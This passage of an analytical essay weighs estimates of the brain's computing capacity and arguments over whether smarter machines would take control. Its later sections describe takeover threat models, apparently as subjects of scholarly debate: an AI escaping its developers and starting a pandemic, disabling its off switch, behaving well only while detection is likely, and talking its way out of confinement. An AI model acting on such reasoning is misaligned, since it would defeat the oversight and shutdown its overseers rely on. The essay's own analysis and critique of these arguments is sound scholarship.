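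The difference between species also depends on disputed assumptions about NMDA receptors. When Aizenbud and colleagues gave every cell rat synapses, the difference became much smaller. In their human settings, these receptors are more numerous and more sensitive to voltage. But *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, a review, cites recordings by Testa-Silva and colleagues in which human dendrites were significantly worse than mouse dendrites at producing NMDA spikes, probably because human dendrites are thicker.

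Dendrites may matter for learning too. Petrovici (2026), in *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, argues that a neuron can hold several signals at once in separate compartments, which lets each synapse compute an error and correct itself. The brain could then do something like gradient descent, the method that trains most artificial networks. A training step for an artificial network takes about three times as much computation as running it, and a similar multiple for the brain would hardly change an estimate this uncertain.

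### Glia, neuromodulators and gap junctions

The usual counts also leave out glia (brain cells other than neurons), neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust many neurons at once) and gap junctions (channels that let current pass directly between neurons). Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues conclude in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) that the importance of all three remains poorly understood.

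A process can be important to the brain and still take little computation to simulate. A neuromodulator such as dopamine may change the behaviour of millions of neurons, but a program could represent that by adjusting a few shared numbers several times a second. Glia also signal slowly, over seconds. Gap junctions are fast, so a program would have to update them as often as voltages, but they are much rarer in the adult cortex than ordinary synapses. Carlsmith's guess that such signals add little to the total is reasonable, though no experiment has confirmed it.

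### The cost of each level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 study of brain emulation estimated the compute needed to run models of the whole human brain at different levels of detail, five of which are listed below.

| Level | What the model follows | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Population model | The average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Spiking network | Every neuron's spikes and every synapse | 10^18 |
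| Electrophysiology | Voltages and ion channels in each part of each cell | 10^22 |
| Metabolism | The above, plus concentrations of chemicals | 10^25 |
| Single molecules | The random behaviour of individual molecules | 10^43 |

A more detailed model has more parts, tracks more quantities in each part and usually needs shorter time steps, and these increases multiply. The figure for a spiking network matches the computation needed to update every synapse a thousand times a second. Suppose we divide each of 10^11 neurons into 1,000 compartments, spend 1,000 FLOP per step on the voltage and channels of each compartment, and take 40,000 steps a second to keep up with the voltage. The total is 4 × 10^21 FLOP per second, close to the figure for electrophysiology. Tracking dozens or hundreds of chemicals in every compartment raises the total further.

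The estimate jumps so much at the level of single molecules because the brain has so many of them and they move so fast. It contains about 4 × 10^25 molecules of water alone, and molecular simulations usually advance about 10^-15 seconds per step. Simulating the water would therefore take about 4 × 10^40 molecule updates a second, or about 10^43 FLOP per second at a few hundred FLOP per update.

The table lists the computing power required at each level but doesn't show which level a machine needs. At the 2007 workshop behind the study, most participants guessed that emulation would need a level between a spiking network and metabolism, or 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. They were discussing how to reproduce a brain's internal processes, which is a harder goal than matching its abilities.

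### How much of the detail does useful work

The size of a network that imitates a neuron doesn't set a minimum on how much useful work the neuron does. Beniaguev and colleagues said their network's size was an upper bound, since their training might have missed a much smaller network that does equally well. They released their data so that others could look for one.

In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) suspected that the earlier network was large because its design suited the task badly. It had no memory, so it had to recompute the cell's state from a long stretch of past input each time. Their model instead keeps about twenty running values that fade at different rates, much as voltages and chemical concentrations do in a real cell. It matched the earlier network's accuracy on the same simulated neuron with about 53,000 parameters. A variant that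 first adds up the inputs from neighbouring synapses on each branch needed only about 8,000.

By the same arithmetic, 8,000 parameters come to about 1.6 × 10^7 FLOP/s for each neuron and 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s for the brain. The better design lowered the estimate by a factor of more than a thousand without any new knowledge about the neuron, and an even better one could lower it further.

It is still 16 times the top of Carlsmith's range, mostly because of how often the model updates. The simulated neuron had 1,278 input channels, so the small model uses about 12 FLOP per channel every millisecond. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each arriving spike, so 12 is well within his limits. But he assumes a spike arrives at each input once a second or less, while the model updates a thousand times a second. The remaining dispute is largely about how much has to be computed between spikes. NMDA receptors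 give some reason to think that some computation is needed then, because their current lasts for tens of milliseconds and changes the effect of whatever arrives next.

We also don't know whether a brain needs its neurons to be this precise. The simulated cell received random input, and the imitation had to match its response to the millisecond. A neuron in a working brain may use only a small part of what it can do. A direct test would compare how well networks of simple units and networks of complex units perform with the same amount of computation. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) takes a step toward this test with networks of Spieler's neurons, which let researchers change the complexity of each neuron separately from the number of neurons.

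Noise is another reason to ignore fine detail. A spike that reaches a synapse often fails to release any chemical signal, and the same sight or sound rarely produces exactly the same spikes twice, so the brain can't depend on the exact position of every molecule. *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (2026) points out that researchers can usefully treat neurons as simple on-off units whose individual errors cancel out across large groups.

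This reply is convincing against the figure of 10^43 but weak against the research on dendrites, because the dendritic spikes that Gidon and colleagues recorded averaged 44 millivolts, far too large for random fluctuations to hide.

### A microprocessor on the neuroscientist's bench

Experts who start from simple models and experts who start from the full complexity of the cell can look at the same recordings and keep their own views. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, both of whom Carlsmith consulted, showed in 2017 why more recordings might not settle the disagreement. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* they applied the methods of neuroscience to the 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early home computers and the Atari games console. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, so anyone can check the conclusions those methods produce.

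The chip has about 3,500 transistors. Jonas and Kording simulated all of them while the chip ran three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which stood in for an animal's behaviour. They removed transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study brain damage, and found some whose removal stopped only one game. These transistors perform small, general steps that only that game happens to need, so it would be a mistake to conclude that any of them is specifically a Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors that responded to the brightness of the screen, and for patterns in the activity of the whole chip. They found plenty of structure, but the methods did not reveal how the chip processes information.

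The researchers studying the chip had its complete wiring diagram and a record of every transistor at every moment, and they could repeat any experiment perfectly. Neuroscientists have nothing close to this. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet recorded every spike from nearly all the neurons in the brain of any animal. If ideal data don't reveal what a simple chip computes, much poorer data are unlikely to show how much of a neuron's activity is computation and how much is a side effect.

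Unlike a microprocessor, a brain evolved without a blueprint and usually survives the loss of a few cells, so some of these methods may work better on brains. The study gives reason to be cautious about the methods, but it supports neither low estimates nor high ones.

### Objections to any figure at all

Carlsmith assumes that a powerful enough computer could in principle perform any cognitive task that a brain can. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose denies this. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and later work, he starts from Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent system of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. Penrose argues that if a program captured everything a mathematician could ever prove, she could construct a statement that the program couldn't prove and see that it was true, so she could do something the program couldn't. If he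 is right, no number of FLOP/s would enable a computer to do everything a brain can.

The usual reply is that Gödel's proof guarantees the statement is true only if the rules are consistent. The mathematician would have to know that a program as complicated as her own mind never contradicts itself, which she can't. Real mathematicians also make mistakes. Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that the non-computable step happens through quantum effects in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. Tegmark calculated in 2000 that such quantum states would last at most about 10^-13 seconds, far too short to affect a spike that lasts a millisecond. Hameroff disputes Tegmark's assumptions, but few neuroscientists accept the proposal.

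Other critics hold that thinking depends on the body as well as the brain. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in the 1980s and 1990s that intelligence develops through acting in the world, and that a robot can often look at its surroundings instead of computing a model of them. In 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer described mechanical legs that walk down a gentle slope without a motor or computer, because their shape and weight produce the gait. A FLOP/s figure for the brain leaves out what the body contributes in this way.

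But this is a reason to give a machine a body, or to add the computation needed to simulate one. It doesn't rule out estimating the brain's share of the computation. The body also matters less for some tasks than for others. Reviewing a scientific paper requires eyes and hands, or substitutes, but not legs. The objection is stronger for learning, since people gain much of their understanding by moving around and handling things.

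The philosopher John Searle questioned whether the brain has a computing capacity to measure. He argued around 1990 that nothing is a computer in itself, and that an object becomes one only when people interpret its physical states as symbols. If they can interpret those states freely enough, the molecules moving in a wall could count as running a word processor. The brain's capacity would then depend entirely on who was describing it.

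David Chalmers, another philosopher, replied that running a program requires more than a sequence of states that somebody can match to the program's steps. The system must also be organised so that it would have responded correctly to different input. A computer running a word processor would show a different letter if you pressed a different key, but the wall would not respond in this way. This answers the extreme version of Searle's argument, but the same brain can still be reasonably described in several ways, which is why Carlsmith asks only for a figure that is big enough.

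## The view that greater intelligence brings control over the environment

Some people expect machines that are more intelligent than humans to gain more control over the environment than humans have. They usually argue from what humans have done to other animals.

1. Humans control what happens to other species.
2. They do so because of their brains, not their strength.
3. Machines with greater cognitive ability would stand to humans as humans stand to other species.

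It follows that such machines would control what happens to humans.

The first premise is true of gorillas, whose survival depends on what people decide about forests and hunting. It is less true of rats and mosquitoes, which have survived long and expensive campaigns against them, so even a very large advantage in intelligence doesn't bring complete control.

The argument is usually called the "gorilla problem", a name from *Human Compatible* (2019) by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes much more intelligent machines. Russell compares humans' position to that of gorillas. Their ancestors accidentally started the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have no future beyond what people allow them. An earlier version of the comparison appears in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), where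 opponents of machinery fear that people will become to machines what animals are to people. Alan Turing cited the novel in 1951 when he told an audience in Manchester to expect machines to take control.

### Where the versions differ

Writers since Turing have meant different things by greater machine intelligence. Some mean computing capacity, others the ability to solve problems, and a few define intelligence so broadly that it already includes control over the environment.

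I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) argues that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good did not conclude that people would lose control. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and calls it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good (1959) had already written, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, that the outcome might be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

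In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, largely because computer hardware was improving so steadily. He accepted that it might never arrive if single neurons compute far more than the usual estimates allow. He also attributed human dominance to speed. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that a machine that did this much faster still would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He thought people might also become superhuman through closer links with computers, in which case some humans would share this advantage.

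Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes more steps between intelligence and power. In his account, a modest advantage in general intelligence led humans to develop language, technology and complex social organisation, and the advantage compounded as each generation built on the work of the last. He concludes that a superintelligent machine could become very powerful, and later chapters discuss the skills that might make it so, including strategy, hacking, persuasion and technological research.

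Russell defines a person or machine as more intelligent the more reliably we can expect it to achieve its objectives. This makes the third premise nearly true by definition. If a machine is more intelligent than people in this sense, and its objectives conflict with theirs, we should expect it to win. But the definition makes it much harder to show that any machine is more intelligent than people. Exam results wouldn't be enough, because a machine could answer every question correctly and still be unable to get anything done against opposition.

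Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They also define intelligence broadly. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, part of the book's online supplement, they say they mean the property that separates humans from mice, not the one that separates nerds from jocks, so charm and political skill count. The machine they fear would be "smarter than humanity collectively" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). That is a much higher standard than Good's, which required only that the machine surpass any one person.

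Popular versions of the argument often skip the steps between intelligence and control. *AI Risk Management Navigating Myths and Realities* (Campanella, 2024) goes straight from humans' "much bigger brains" to "effective world domination". A reader could conclude that a computer with more FLOP/s than a brain is already a threat. Vinge's hardware trend supports a forecast about capacity, and a machine's test scores support a claim about its ability, but a claim about control also requires an explanation of how the machine would act on the world and why people couldn't stop it.

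### A threefold growth in brain size

The best support for the second premise is that a fairly small change in the brain seems to have had very large effects. Australopithecines, human relatives who lived in Africa three million years ago, had brains of about 450 cubic centimetres, only a little larger than a chimpanzee's. Modern human brains have much the same parts but are three times as large, averaging about 1,350 cubic centimetres. Modern humans have travelled to the Moon, while chimpanzees number a few hundred thousand at most and people control where they can live.

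Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a modest increase can carry a mind past a threshold. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they write that nobody knows where the thresholds for AI are, and that a model three or four times larger might be enough, or AI might need an entirely different architecture.

Tripling the resources can't be enough by itself to produce a change like the one from ape to human. The computation used to train leading AI systems grew by a factor of about 3.6 a year between 2020 and 2025. Training compute is only a loose counterpart of brain size, but it grew by a larger factor each year than the hominin brain did over its whole evolution, and no single year brought a comparable change. A threshold would explain this, but if we don't know where it is, we can't tell whether the next tripling will matter more than the last.

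The timing also weakens the argument. Human brains had reached roughly their present size by 200,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Most of the growth in human control over the environment came after that, with little change in the brain. Large brains may well have been necessary, but something else was needed too, and knowledge accumulated over generations is a strong candidate.

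### A hundred thousand copies at ten times the pace

Machines could also have advantages that a larger brain wouldn't provide. Chips switch far faster than neurons fire. A program can be running on a second computer within minutes, it doesn't sleep, and its copies start with everything the original has learned. If a doctor takes ten years to train, 100,000 doctors take a million years of training between them, while a machine would have to learn medicine once. (The copies would also start with the original's mistakes, so 100,000 of them would have fewer independent ideas than 100,000 people.)

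An example shows how these advantages multiply. It needs four assumptions.

- In an hour of its own time, each copy does as much useful work as one skilled researcher does in an hour.
- Each copy runs at ten times human pace.
- Each copy works all 8,760 hours of the year, while a person works 2,000.
- There are 100,000 copies, and the work divides among them without loss.

The output is then:

8,760 × 10 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 44 person-years of work from each copy every year

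44 × 100,000 = 4.4 million person-years of work every year

UNESCO counted about 9 million full-time researchers worldwide in 2018, so the copies would do roughly half as much work as all of them. If each copy needs 10^15 FLOP/s to run at human pace, all the copies together would need 10^21 FLOP/s.

Anyone able to train such a system would probably have enough computing power to run it on this scale. In Cotra's model, short-horizon training takes about 10^32 FLOP, and the finished system needs 10^16 FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP for a year at human pace. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy at human pace for about 300 million years. The 100,000 fast copies would get through a million of those years each calendar year, so the same computation could run all of them for about three centuries.

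The fourth assumption is the weakest. A ten-year project might involve six years of thinking and four years of waiting for cells to grow, materials to age or factories to be built. A copy that works 44 times as fast would finish the thinking in about seven weeks, but the project would still take more than four years. More copies wouldn't shorten the wait either. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would use simulations, extract more from existing data, build in wide margins for error, and use its first experiments to make faster laboratories. Kraus accepts that this could speed up research a great deal, but doubts that it would make the most ambitious inventions easy, especially for a machine that was only moderately superhuman.

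More labour is also different from better thinking. Vinge called a fast version of a human-level mind "weak superhumanity" and thought a better kind of mind was the more important case. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. The same doubt applies to a few million fast chimpanzees. The comparison with other species is about better minds, so it doesn't support the example of the 100,000 copies. The copies would be a threat because of the amount of work they could do, much as a rival country with millions of well-trained scientists might be. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky contrasts the "standard" argument about vastly superior intelligence with his own, which starts from AI systems with human-like abilities in research and planning that coordinate to overthrow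 humanity.

### Whether people are in the gorillas' position

The gorillas' ancestors had no language, institutions or weapons, and they didn't design early humans or supply them with food. People have all these advantages in dealing with AI, and Russell says that AI, unlike an alien invasion, is something "over which we have some say". The gorillas' fate shows how badly a species without language can do against one that has it, but it is much weaker evidence about a contest in which both sides have language, science and weapons.

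The most intelligent people don't usually rule. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this objection uses a narrow meaning of intelligence, and that the differences between people are tiny compared with the difference between people and mice. That is fair, but they then have to show that a machine's lead over humanity would be more like our lead over mice than like one person's lead over another. The editor and writer Kevin Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, answers that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, which does nothing to protect them. His answer shows that a machine needn't be better at everything to be dangerous, but leaves open which abilities would be enough.

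Kraus's general objection is that intelligence is not the same as power. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story in which an AI called Sable escapes its developers, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. Kraus notes that people could make nearly every step harder. Companies could guard their models better, laboratories could check who was using them, and cheap AI systems could read everything a more powerful one writes. Sable would also have to defeat billions of humans, and perhaps billions of other capable AI agents that didn't want a single winner. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents might cooperate with one another instead. Kraus replies that control may be easier than they assume and wouldn't have to be perfect.

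Proponents of this view compare a conflict between humans and a smarter machine to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. This is a better comparison than humans and gorillas because the losing side has language, training and guns. But the soldiers in both armies have the same brains, and the modern army wins because it has two more centuries of accumulated knowledge and the factories to use it. A machine would have to gain a similar lead and then manufacture the weapons before anyone stopped it. At 44 times the human pace, two hundred years of thinking would take about four and a half years, and the building would take longer.

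People can see this rival coming, but they may not act. Vinge argued that governments would continue developing it even if they were terrified, because each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban would only let someone else get there first. Russell also thinks a halt to research is very unlikely, given the value of human-level AI. People might also lose control gradually, without a fight. Russell describes how airlines first used computers to draw up flight schedules, then to assign crews, and eventually to reroute planes when something went wrong. Each change was sensible but left people with fewer decisions to make.

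Russell reports that AI researchers most often reply that people could always switch the machine off. He answers that a superintelligent machine would have thought of that, and compares the plan to expecting to beat AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares. Vinge makes a similar point about locking a machine up. He asks readers to imagine being held by captors who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. The prisoner could do a year's thinking in about half a minute of the captors' time, and would sooner or later come up with helpful advice that would also set the prisoner free.

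Both replies are persuasive if the gap in ability is enormous. But the comparison with Go leaves out the starting position. Two Go players begin with an empty board, whereas people would begin with control of the off switch, the power stations and the police. A strong Go player can lose to a much weaker one who starts with enough extra stones. The main dispute is over how large a handicap superior intelligence can overcome, and we can't settle it from the history of humans and gorillas.

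### Whether a machine would try to take control

A machine able to dominate people might have no reason to do so. The psychologist Steven Pinker says that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, argues that machines won't have an instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in.

Russell replies that no instinct is necessary. A machine given the objective of fetching coffee will, if it is intelligent enough, understand that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so disabling its off switch becomes a useful step towards the coffee. Money, computing power and knowledge are useful for almost any objective, so a machine may seek them without greed or ambition. Yudkowsky and Soares add that training a machine to succeed also trains it to behave as if it wants things. A chess program,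 for example, defends its queen because doing so helps it win.

This is a good answer to Pinker and LeCun, but it shows only that resisting people can be useful, not that it is the machine's best option. Suppose there is a 1% chance that somebody will switch the coffee machine off before it finishes. Disabling the switch would remove that risk, but anyone who notices the attempt will shut the machine down. If people would notice 5% of the time, the machine is more likely to deliver the coffee by leaving the switch alone, but if they would notice only 0.1% of the time, it does better by disabling the switch. The motive to resist therefore depends partly on the machine's ability to avoid detection. A machine that cooperates while people can easily catch it may stop once it gets better at avoiding detection, even if its objective stays the same, so good behaviour in a weaker machine is poor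 evidence of how a stronger one will behave.

Russell doesn't conclude that domination is inevitable. He attributes the risk to the practice of giving machines a fixed objective, which people can never specify completely, and he wants to replace that practice. If he and others succeed, a machine could be far more capable than people and still let them switch it off.

The people who own such a machine would have their own motives, and it could give them more control over the world than anyone has had before. Good (1962) thought there should eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations. His stated reason was that several machines might conflict with one another.

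## The view that human control rests on culture, numbers and resources

Some writers accept that people control what happens to gorillas but deny that the power of individual human brains explains this. One person alone in a forest has little more control over it than a gorilla, and may well starve there. These writers argue that people control the environment because they work together in huge numbers, inherit knowledge built up over thousands of generations, and own tools, land and factories. A machine that merely outdid one human brain would have none of these advantages.

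### Animals with more neurons than people

If brain power explained control, the animals with the biggest brains should have a good deal of it. The African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times the human average, yet people largely decide where elephants can live. The usual reply is that most of these neurons have other functions. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found 97.5% of them in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, and suggest that they may be involved in using the trunk or making very low-pitched calls. The elephant's cerebral cortex weighs twice as much as a human's but has only a third as many neurons. The elephant figures all come from one adult male.

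Whales seem to be a stronger example. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, examined ten long-finned pilot whales from a hunt in the Faroe Islands. They estimated an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cerebral cortex in humans. They described this as almost twice the human number and concluded that the number of neocortical neurons can't explain why people are cleverer than whales. The ratio depends on which human count they use, since *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion.

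Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), including Herculano-Houzel, dispute the whale counts in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*. They turned half of a minke whale's brain into an even suspension, counted the cell nuclei in small samples, and used a stain to identify the neurons. They found 3.2 billion neurons in the cortex. An earlier study had found 12.8 billion by counting cells in thin slices under a microscope, as Mortensen's team did.

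| Species | Brain weight | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 5.6 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3.6 kg | 37.2 billion (Mortensen and colleagues), or about 3 billion (predicted by Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues) |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 12.8 billion (earlier count) or 3.2 billion (2025) |
| Chimpanzee | 0.4 kg | 6 to 7 billion |
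| Baboon | 0.15 kg | 2.9 billion |

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues blame the higher figures on sparse sampling. Mortensen's team counted about 198 neurons in each whale, so each counted neuron represented nearly 190 million. But sparse sampling ought to produce errors in both directions, and the figures for all ten pilot whales were more than nine times the prediction, so one of the methods must have some other problem. Measurements in *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums* also suggest that dolphins have densely packed neurons. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues object that those averages ignore the thickness of each layer. This could matter a lot, because the second layer of a bottlenose dolphin's cortex is about twelve times as dense as the outermost layer, which is thick.

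The whale numbers are therefore unsettled. If the lower ones are right, humans have more cortical neurons than any other animal in the table, and the number of cortical neurons may be a reasonable guide to intelligence. It would still be a poor guide to control over other species. Humans have about two and a half times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees and decide where chimpanzees live. Chimpanzees have a similar advantage over baboons, with about twice as many, but they have no such control over them, though they sometimes eat young baboons.

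Whales are also a flawed test because they have no hands and can't light a fire under water, so even a whale with Isaac Newton's mind could not smelt iron. The comparison can show that an intelligent animal also needs some means of acting on the world, but not that intelligence is useless for gaining control.

### The same brain before and after farming

Comparing humans from different periods avoids the problem of different bodies. The main evidence is the long gap between the first brains of modern size and the first farms. *Evolutionary Thinking in Microeconomic Models* would make that gap longer, since it dates the start of our capacity for complex culture to about 250,000 years ago. The first cities are less than 6,000 years old, and steam-powered industry is about 300 years old. Since farming began, the human population has grown from a few million to eight billion.

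The brain's shape may matter as well as its size. Fossil skulls suggest that its shape kept changing until perhaps 35,000 years ago, but that was still more than 20,000 years before the first farms. Climate probably explains part of the delay. The last ice age was dry, with abrupt swings in temperature, and people in several parts of the world took up farming independently within a few thousand years of its end. Because this explanation depends on a change in climate rather than in the brain, it also counts against the idea that brain power was enough.

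### What one generation leaves to the next

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans depend on cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and tools that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. People copy those who seem successful, a few of the copies turn out better than the original, and the next generation starts from those. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* points out that even paper clips and dinner forks were preceded by a series of worse designs.

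A practice can also work without its users knowing why. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, which people remove by leaching and toasting the root at length. Even amounts of cyanide too small to taste do serious harm over the years. A clever cook who skipped a step that seemed pointless would notice nothing wrong, so in this case trusting tradition works better than reasoning independently.

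Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, trace cumulative culture to the way hunter-gatherers live. People often move between camps and cooperate with non-relatives, which lets ideas spread and combine.

In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested whether small children are better than apes at everything or only at learning from others. They gave the same tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On physical tasks, such as keeping track of hidden food or judging quantities, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans 59%. On social tasks, such as following a pointing finger or copying a solution they had just been shown, the children got 74% right and the apes about half that. This fits Henrich's view that humans begin life with a special talent for learning from other people.

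The primatologist Christophe Boesch objected that comparisons of this kind favour the children, who deal with adults of their own species while the apes must make sense of a human. Human adults are far better than apes at physical problems, but because the study tested young children, it can't show how much of that later lead comes from teaching and how much from later brain growth.

Henrich also collects stories of explorers who died where local people lived well. Robert Burke and William Wills starved in 1861 at Cooper Creek in Australia, on the land of the Yandruwandha people. They were eating nardoo, a fern that the Yandruwandha made into flour, but they did not follow the local way of preparing it, which removes much of an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Wills wasted away while eating several pounds of it a day. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

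This story is a cleaner comparison than the one between toddlers and apes because everyone in it had a human brain. It shows that ordinary intelligence can't quickly replace local knowledge, at least for exhausted men with a few weeks to learn. A greater intelligence might still be able to, and chemists with laboratories have since found the enzyme.

### Tasmania

If culture explains what people can do, a group that loses part of its culture should become less capable even though its brains stay the same. Henrich (2004) argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that this happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. He believes that over roughly the next 8,000 years, Tasmanians probably lost bone tools, warm clothing, nets, fishing spears, spear-throwers and boomerangs because there were too few people to maintain difficult skills.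 The science writer Michael Balter, quoted in Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012), puts the island's 18th-century population at about 4,000.

His model assumes that everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. The typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α, but copies vary, with a spread of β, and now and then somebody does better than the teacher. In a population of N people, the average skill changes each generation by:

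β × (ln N + 0.577) − α

Skill grows if β(ln N + 0.577) is greater than α, where N is the population size, and decays if it is smaller. A larger population helps because more people have a chance to surpass the most skilled person. With 4,000 people, ln N + 0.577 is about 8.9, so they keep any skill for which α is less than 8.9 times β and gradually lose harder ones. A skill with α at 5 times β needs only about 83 people, while one at 10 times β needs more than 12,000. The same population can therefore get better at simple skills while it loses complex ones. *Chapter 13 Demography*, from a textbook on models of cultural evolution, also explains this result.

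Critics question both the losses and the explanation for them. The clearest archaeological evidence is that bone tools and fish bones disappear from Tasmanian sites. Most of the other losses are inferred from what mainland Australians used, and some of those tools may have spread on the mainland only after rising seas had cut Tasmania off. Tasmanians may have used bone points to sew warm clothes, which they needed less as the climate grew milder. The anthropologist Dwight Read replied to Henrich in 2006 that the Tasmanians' simple tools were adequate for their conditions.

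Tests elsewhere have given conflicting results. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared ten Pacific island societies and found that those with more people had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones. But when Mark Collard and colleagues compared twenty hunter-gatherer groups in 2005, the risk of running short of food predicted tool complexity and population size did not. The model also assumes that learners can find and copy the most skilled person on the island. If most people learn from their parents instead, population size matters much less.

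Tasmania is therefore the weakest of Henrich's three pieces of evidence. His broader claim doesn't depend on it, because the long delay before farming and the deaths at Cooper Creek show that people with the same brains can differ enormously in what they can do.

### Chollet on intelligence outside the brain

François Chollet, who created Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks, applied this kind of reasoning to machines in a 2017 essay. Yudkowsky (2017) quotes the essay at length and answers it point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*.

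Chollet writes that "intelligence is not a superpower". A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read and would have met few problems that stretched the mind. He argues that most human intelligence is now in books, tools and institutions rather than in brains. A superhuman brain in a human body would therefore probably achieve about as much as a clever person does today. Designing better AI also takes a whole civilisation, so neither one AI nor one person could do it alone.

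Yudkowsky answers with the example of AlphaGo Zero, which played against itself for three days and overtook the knowledge that Go players had built up and passed down over many centuries. A single system can therefore sometimes get far beyond what a civilisation has accumulated. He also cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, playing alone, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together on the internet, and concludes that human brains don't combine very efficiently.

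Both examples have limits. AlphaGo Zero could practise millions of times because a computer can reproduce the rules of Go exactly and with little computation. Nobody can do this for medicine or politics, where learning means trying things in the world and waiting for the result. Kasparov had studied the same chess books as his opponents, so his win shows that thousands of people coordinate badly, but it is weak evidence about what brains can do without culture. Chollet's claim seems to hold only where practice is slow and expensive.

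### Hanson on many small improvements

In a long 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson argued that a single machine is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world. In his view, people and firms become more capable through very many small innovations, most of them made by others. To outgrow the rest, a project that kept to itself would have to improve faster than everyone else combined. If it traded and shared ideas, its rivals would improve along with it.

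This argument concerns one machine taking over and leaves open what machines might do collectively. Hanson expects them to do a great deal. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of emulated human brains that doubles in size about every month, while ordinary people live off their investments and no longer run things.

### Vinding on a step that happens once

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), the philosopher Magnus Vinding rejects the comparison between species. He calls the gap in understanding and technology between chimpanzees and modern humans "a zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated", because humans have symbolic language and technology that accumulates, and chimpanzees essentially don't. He argues that a machine might use language and build on past knowledge better than people do, but that people already do both, so it can't have the kind of lead over us that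 we have over chimpanzees.

Chimpanzees do pass on a few traditions, such as cracking nuts with stones, so their cultural accumulation is not quite zero. Direct copying of skills may be a further step of the same kind. Computers can copy a trained program exactly, but people can't copy a skill directly from one brain to another. If going from almost no accumulation to some made such a difference, going from no direct copying to perfect copying might too.

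### Narayanan and Kapoor on intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that people who warn about superintelligence confuse intelligence with power. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, which is what control means here. They point out that modern people differ little biologically from ancient ones but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. They conclude that people should worry less about a machine's intelligence and more about how much power they give it.

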